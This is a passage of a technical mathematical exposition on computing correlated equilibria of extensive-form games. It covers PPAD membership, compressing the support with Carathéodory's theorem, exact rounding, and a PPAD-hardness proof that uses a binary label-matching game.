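The first step, and the only hard one, is Etessami's proof that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium of a game tree is in PPAD for any number of players. Given a game tree and a tolerance ε, which may be exponentially small, the problem is to find strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone.

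Daskalakis, Alex Fabrikant and Papadimitriou had published a similar theorem, but Etessami found a gap in their proof sketch. They assumed that the players' strategies always determine how likely each position in an information set is, which fails if play never reaches the set. They sent him a correction, but he used a different approach that avoids the problem.

Etessami's proof assigns a separate agent to each information set. This can go wrong if some moves have probability zero. Suppose a player can stop and get 0, or go on and then choose left for −1 or right for 1. The plan "stop, and go left if you get there" is not optimal, but neither agent can improve it alone. Going on leads to −1, and switching to right changes nothing because the game has already stopped. If every move has at least a tiny probability, the second decision sometimes matters, so its agent chooses right, and the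 first agent then goes on. Etessami constructs a map from a polynomial number of additions, multiplications and maxima. Its fixed points are strategies that give every move positive probability, but only a tiny probability to any move that is not a best reply.

### Few plans for each player

The next step turns each player's strategy into a lottery over at most dᵢ + 1 complete plans, where dᵢ is the dimension of player i's polytope. This dimension equals the total number of actions across the player's information sets minus the number of those sets.

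In the hundred-card game, d₁ is 100 and the conversion is simple. The mediator draws one number u between 0 and 1 and recommends a bet on every card whose betting probability is above u, which gives each card the right betting probability. As u rises from 0 to 1, the plan changes at most a hundred times, so there are at most 101 plans.

The mediator draws each player's plan independently, which makes the lottery an ε-NFCE. But the lottery covers every combination of the players' plans, which is too many to list when there are many players.

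### Compressing the lottery

The lottery contains far more detail than the obedience conditions need. Suppose player i hears the plan s and considers playing t instead. The gain, multiplied by the probability of hearing s, is linear in the difference between the path probabilities of t and s. All such differences lie in a space of dimension dᵢ, so dᵢ averages determine the gain from every alternative plan, even if there are 2^100 of them. Player i can hear at most dᵢ + 1 different plans, which makes dᵢ(dᵢ + 1) averages. By Carathéodory's theorem, some lottery with at most

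K = 1 + Σᵢ dᵢ(dᵢ + 1)

profiles has exactly the same averages, and therefore the same deviation gains, as the original.

Cheval and colleagues build this shorter lottery one player at a time, because an algorithm can't write out the longer one first. They start with a list of player 1's plans and their probabilities. For each partial profile on the list, they compute the averages that would result if the remaining players drew their plans independently. Each average takes one sum over the leaves. They then extend every partial profile by every plan of the next player and solve a linear program for new weights that leave the averages unchanged. A corner solution gives positive weight to at most K partial profiles, and the algorithm discards the rest.

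For example, suppose chance picks two of twenty players to play a game with two actions each, and neither is told who the opponent is. The tree has 1,331 positions, and dᵢ = 1 for every player, so K = 1 + 20 · 2 = 41. The algorithm never holds more than 82 partial profiles, although there are 1,048,576 complete ones. The limit of 41 equals the one that Jiang and Leyton-Brown's algorithm gives for twenty players with two strategies each.

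The three-player game that exposed the flaw in the ellipsoid algorithm is a smaller example. Each player chooses 0 or 1 and receives the number of players who chose 1, or nothing if all three did. As a tree, with the players moving in turn without seeing each other's choices, the game has 15 positions, 8 of them leaves. Each dᵢ is 1, so K = 1 + 3 · 2 = 7. The game has a Nash equilibrium in which each player chooses 1 with probability 1/√3, which is irrational. If they all use the rational approximation 0.577 instead, choosing 1 gives a player an expected payoff about 0.0012 higher than choosing 0.

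The list grows from two partial profiles to four and then to eight complete ones, which is one too many. The linear program can drop the profile in which everyone chooses 0. The three profiles with a single 1 then get probability 0.1335 each, the three with two 1s get 0.1333 each, and the profile with three 1s gets 0.1997. The players' choices are no longer independent, but each player's gain from switching is unchanged for either recommendation.

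### From a tiny error to none

The final step keeps the listed profiles and uses a linear program to find the probabilities that make the largest deviation gain, t, as small as possible. In the three-player game, t can reach zero. One solution gives probability 2/15 to each of the six profiles with one or two 1s, and 1/5 to the profile with three 1s.

To check it, suppose a player hears "1" and considers playing 0 instead. With probability 6/15, the mediator has recommended 1 to this player and at most one other, and switching loses 1. With probability 3/15, it has recommended 1 to everybody, and switching gains 2, so the expected change is zero. A player who hears "0" would gain 1 by switching with probability 4/15 and lose 2 with probability 2/15, which also cancel. An exact correlated equilibrium with simple fractions is therefore close to the compressed version of the irrational Nash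 equilibrium.

In general, an error as large as 0.0012 might not disappear. A list of profiles can support a lottery that is nearly an equilibrium without supporting an exact one. Cheval and colleagues rule this out by making the first step precise enough. The smallest possible t occurs at a corner of the linear program, where at most K + 1 equations determine all the unknowns. By Cramer's rule, t is then a ratio of two determinants of whole numbers. Let B be the product of the denominators of all the chance probabilities and payoffs in the tree, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The determinant in the denominator is at most ((K + 1)B)^(K+1), so t is either exactly zero or at least

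η = 1/((K + 1)B)^(K+1).

If the approximate Nash equilibrium has ε = η/2, the compressed lottery shows that the smallest t is below η. The smallest t must therefore be zero, so the linear program returns an exact NFCE.

In the three-player tree, the scaled payoffs are 0, 1/2 and 1, and 1/2 appears nine times. B is therefore 512, η is 1/(8 · 512)⁸ = 2^(−96), and the theorem requires an error of at most 2^(−97), about 6 × 10^(−30). Three digits were enough for this game, so this is far more precision than necessary. But 97 binary digits are still few, and for every tree the number of digits is polynomial in the input size.

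The algorithm solves one PPAD problem and does everything else in polynomial time. This does not suggest that NFCEs are hard to find. The same method works for payoff tables, where finding a correlated equilibrium is easy, yet the method does it by computing a Nash equilibrium, which is harder. A polynomial-time algorithm for trees, if one exists, would have to avoid that step.

The correction step works on any sufficiently precise ε-NFCE given as a short list, whether or not it came from a Nash equilibrium. A method for computing exponentially precise NFCEs as explicit lists would therefore also give exact ones with a little more work.

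### How long the list has to be

Fabrizio Germano and Gábor Lugosi had already proved in 2007 that a table game in which player i has mᵢ strategies has a correlated equilibrium with at most K = 1 + Σᵢ mᵢ(mᵢ − 1) profiles. Stein (2007), in *Characterization and Computation of Equilibria in Infinite Games*, gave a shorter proof using Carathéodory's theorem and extended the bound to separable games, where each payoff is a sum of products with one factor per player and players may have infinitely many strategies.

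Game trees are separable because the path probabilities provide such factors. Cheval and colleagues note that Stein's theorem therefore implies the bound K for trees, and that their contribution is to compute an equilibrium meeting this bound within PPAD. For a table, dᵢ = mᵢ − 1 and the two formulas agree. For two players with ten strategies each, the bound is 181, which is trivial because the table has only 100 cells.

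Some games need nearly as many profiles as the bound allows. In *Small-Support Approximate Correlated Equilibria*, Babichenko, Barman and Peretz (2013) cite a generalisation of rock-paper-scissors to m moves. In its only correlated equilibrium, both players choose uniformly and independently, so the list must include all m² profiles.

Approximate equilibria need far fewer strategy profiles. Babichenko and colleagues proved that, for a fixed ε, every game with n players and m strategies each has an ε-correlated equilibrium that uses a number of profiles polynomial in log m and log n. Sampling profiles at random from an exact equilibrium can fail badly. Suppose two players play matching pennies and the mediator also tells both of them the same random number between 1 and m, which affects no payoff. In a sample of m profiles, about 37% of the numbers appear exactly once, and a player who hears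 one of those numbers knows what the opponent will do. Babichenko and colleagues avoid this by sampling from an approximate Nash equilibrium in which each player uses only a few strategies. This leaves far fewer deviation rules, so a short sample is enough to guard against all of them at once.

For two players, their bound is on the order of log²m/ε⁴. *Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (Soleymani, Jaillet and colleagues, 2026) proves that no better bound is possible, even for zero-sum games, unless ε shrinks quickly as m grows. The proof fills the payoff table with random entries of +1 and −1. If a player's recommendation narrows the opponent down to s equally likely moves, the best of the m random rows earns about √(log m/s) on average against those moves, so s must be at least about log m/ε² to keep the gain below ε.

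The same holds for the other player. If every recommended row and every recommended column contains at least s profiles, then at least s rows contain at least s profiles each, so there are at least s² profiles in total. Most of the proof deals with moves that are not equally likely. The product of two independent strategies with short lists achieves this length, so with two players, correlation cannot make the list substantially shorter in the worst case. For coarse correlated equilibria, about log m/ε² profiles are enough. Soleymani and colleagues conclude that when learners see only the profiles they actually play, a record of too few rounds cannot be an approximate correlated equilibrium of such a game, however well the players learn.

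Finding the shortest list can be much harder than finding an equilibrium. Babichenko and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to find an exact correlated equilibrium with the smallest support, meaning the shortest list, even in two-player zero-sum games given as payoff tables. In their game, player 1 picks one of several given triples, player 2 picks an element, and player 1 wins if the triple contains it. With nine elements, player 1 has an optimal strategy that uses only three triples exactly when three of the triples cover every element once. Deciding whether such a cover exists is NP-hard in general. In a correlated equilibrium of a zero-sum game, the opponent's conditional distribution given any recommendation is an optimal strategy, so the shortest list reveals the smallest optimal strategy.

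### A matching game that uses up the list

Cheval and colleagues also limit the number of profiles, but an equilibrium always exists within their limit. For two players, the limit is (d₁ + 1)(d₂ + 1) profiles, the length of the uncompressed product in the algorithm above. They prove that finding an exact NFCE within this limit is PPAD-hard, so the problem is PPAD-complete.

The construction starts from a table game with r actions for each player and payoffs between 0 and 1. Chen, Deng and Teng proved that it is PPAD-hard to find strategies for such a game from which neither player can gain more than 1/r by deviating. In the new tree, a fair coin that both players see decides whether they play the table game or a second game, in which each player names one of m labels. In the second game, player 1 wins 1 if the labels match, and player 2 wins 1 if they differ.

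An ordinary tree for the matching game would need m² leaves. Cheval and colleagues instead make m a power of two and have the players name their labels one binary digit at a time, each choosing a digit without seeing the other's. The game ends at the first disagreement, and player 2 wins. If all the digits agree, player 1 wins. This part of the tree has only 6m − 5 positions. A full plan for the whole tree includes one action for the table game and digits for every stage of the matching game, and these digits together determine one label.

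An exact equilibrium must make the labels unpredictable. Let p be the probability that they match. On hearing a plan, player 1 could keep the recommended table action but name the label that player 2 is most likely to have, which has probability at least 1/m. Since obeying must be at least as good, p is at least 1/m. Player 2 could instead name the label that player 1 is least likely to have, which has probability at most 1/m, so p is at most 1/m. Hence p equals 1/m, which is possible only if the most likely and the least likely label always have probability exactly 1/m. So even after hearing an entire plan, each player considers all the other's labels equally likely. All m² pairs of labels must therefore occur, and the list has at least m² profiles.

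The limit allows only slightly more than that, which is too little to correlate the table actions. To toss a coin between two pairs of table actions, for example, the mediator would have to list every pair of labels twice, once for each outcome. The mediator can make each player's table action depend on that player's label without lengthening the list, but the labels are independent, so the actions would be too.

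Cheval and colleagues turn this into a precise bound using entropy, which measures uncertainty on a logarithmic scale. A pair of plans drawn from a list of κ profiles has entropy at most ln κ. Given either player's plan, the other's still has entropy at least ln m because of the label. Subtracting these two entropies from that of the pair leaves the information the plans share, which is at most ln κ − 2 ln m = ln(κ/m²). The table actions are parts of the plans, so they can't share more.

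For r = 10, the proof sets m to 8,192, the smallest power of two that is at least 8r³. The tree then has 49,259 positions, and d₁ = d₂ = 8,200. The limit is 8,201² = 67,256,401 profiles, and the labels alone use 8,192² = 67,108,864, which leaves 0.2%. The shared information is at most 0.0022. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event under the joint distribution of the table actions differs from its probability under independent choices by at most √(0.0022/2), about 0.033.

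The reduction sets each player's strategy in the table game to the frequencies with which the list recommends each action to that player. In an exact NFCE, a player cannot gain by ignoring the advice for the table game and always using one fixed action. If the players instead drew their actions independently with the same frequencies, the payoff from the fixed action would stay the same, and following the frequencies would give a payoff within 0.033 of following the advice. So no player can gain more than 0.033, well below the required 0.1. For general r, the same argument gives a bound below 1/r, and the tree's size is proportional to r³. An algorithm that always finds an NFCE within the limit would solve the original PPAD-hard problem.

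They also prove hardness when the limit is |V|²/36 rounded down, where |V| is the number of positions. This version requires m to be at least 8r⁴, which gives a tree with 786,539 positions when r = 10. The limit is too low for some small trees. Ordinary matching pennies has seven positions, so the limit would be one profile, but no single profile is an equilibrium. To make sure that a solution always exists, they use the larger of the two limits.

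These trees also show that the quadratic length in the upper bound is sometimes necessary. The matching part has about 6m positions, and every exact NFCE needs at least m² profiles, or about |V|²/36.

### Why the limit has to be tight

The proof fails if the list may be twice as long. With κ = 2m², the distance from independent choices could be as large as √(ln 2/2), about 0.59, which is too large to be useful for a game with payoffs between 0 and 1. The bound K, which the general algorithm guarantees for any number of players, is also too large, since for r = 10 it is 134,496,401, slightly more than 2m². For two players, the algorithm meets the tighter limit by skipping the compression step.

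The trees in the proof become easy if the list can be somewhat longer. A linear program finds a correlated equilibrium of the ten-by-ten table game, with at most 100 profiles. The mediator can draw from it and independently give each player a uniformly random label. No player can gain by deviating in the matching game, because the labels are uniform and independent, or in the table game, because the advice is a correlated equilibrium and the labels reveal nothing about it. This gives an exact NFCE with at most 100 · m² profiles, about 6.7 billion. For general r, the list has at most r²m² profiles, which is polynomial in the size of the tree. The hardness therefore comes from the limit on the list's length, not from the exponential number of plans. The same proof would work if the combined game were a payoff table with m · r strategies for each player, where a linear program finds an unrestricted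 correlated equilibrium in polynomial time.

Choosing a different game can't extend this method very far. The method needs a tree in which every equilibrium needs nearly as many profiles as the list may contain. Every tree with N leaves has an NFCE with at most 1 + N(N − 1) profiles, so the method fails when the list may contain N³ profiles. The theorem of Anagnostides and colleagues for polytope games holds for every polynomial limit on the list's length, because their proof recovers a fixed point from the equilibrium however the mediator uses the list.

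The argument also depends on exact obedience, or on an error small enough for the correction step to remove. At a tolerance of 0.1, the matching game with 8,192 labels has an equilibrium in which the mediator draws each player's label independently from the same ten. Player 1 can't match more than a tenth of the time, and player 2, who wins nine times out of ten, gains only 0.1 by naming an unused label. The mediator needs only 100 pairs of labels instead of 67 million, which leaves plenty of room in the list for correlated table actions.

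Cheval and colleagues leave open whether finding an NFCE of a game tree is PPAD-hard with no limit on the list, and whether it stays hard under more generous limits than their theorem covers, including larger constant multiples of |V|².
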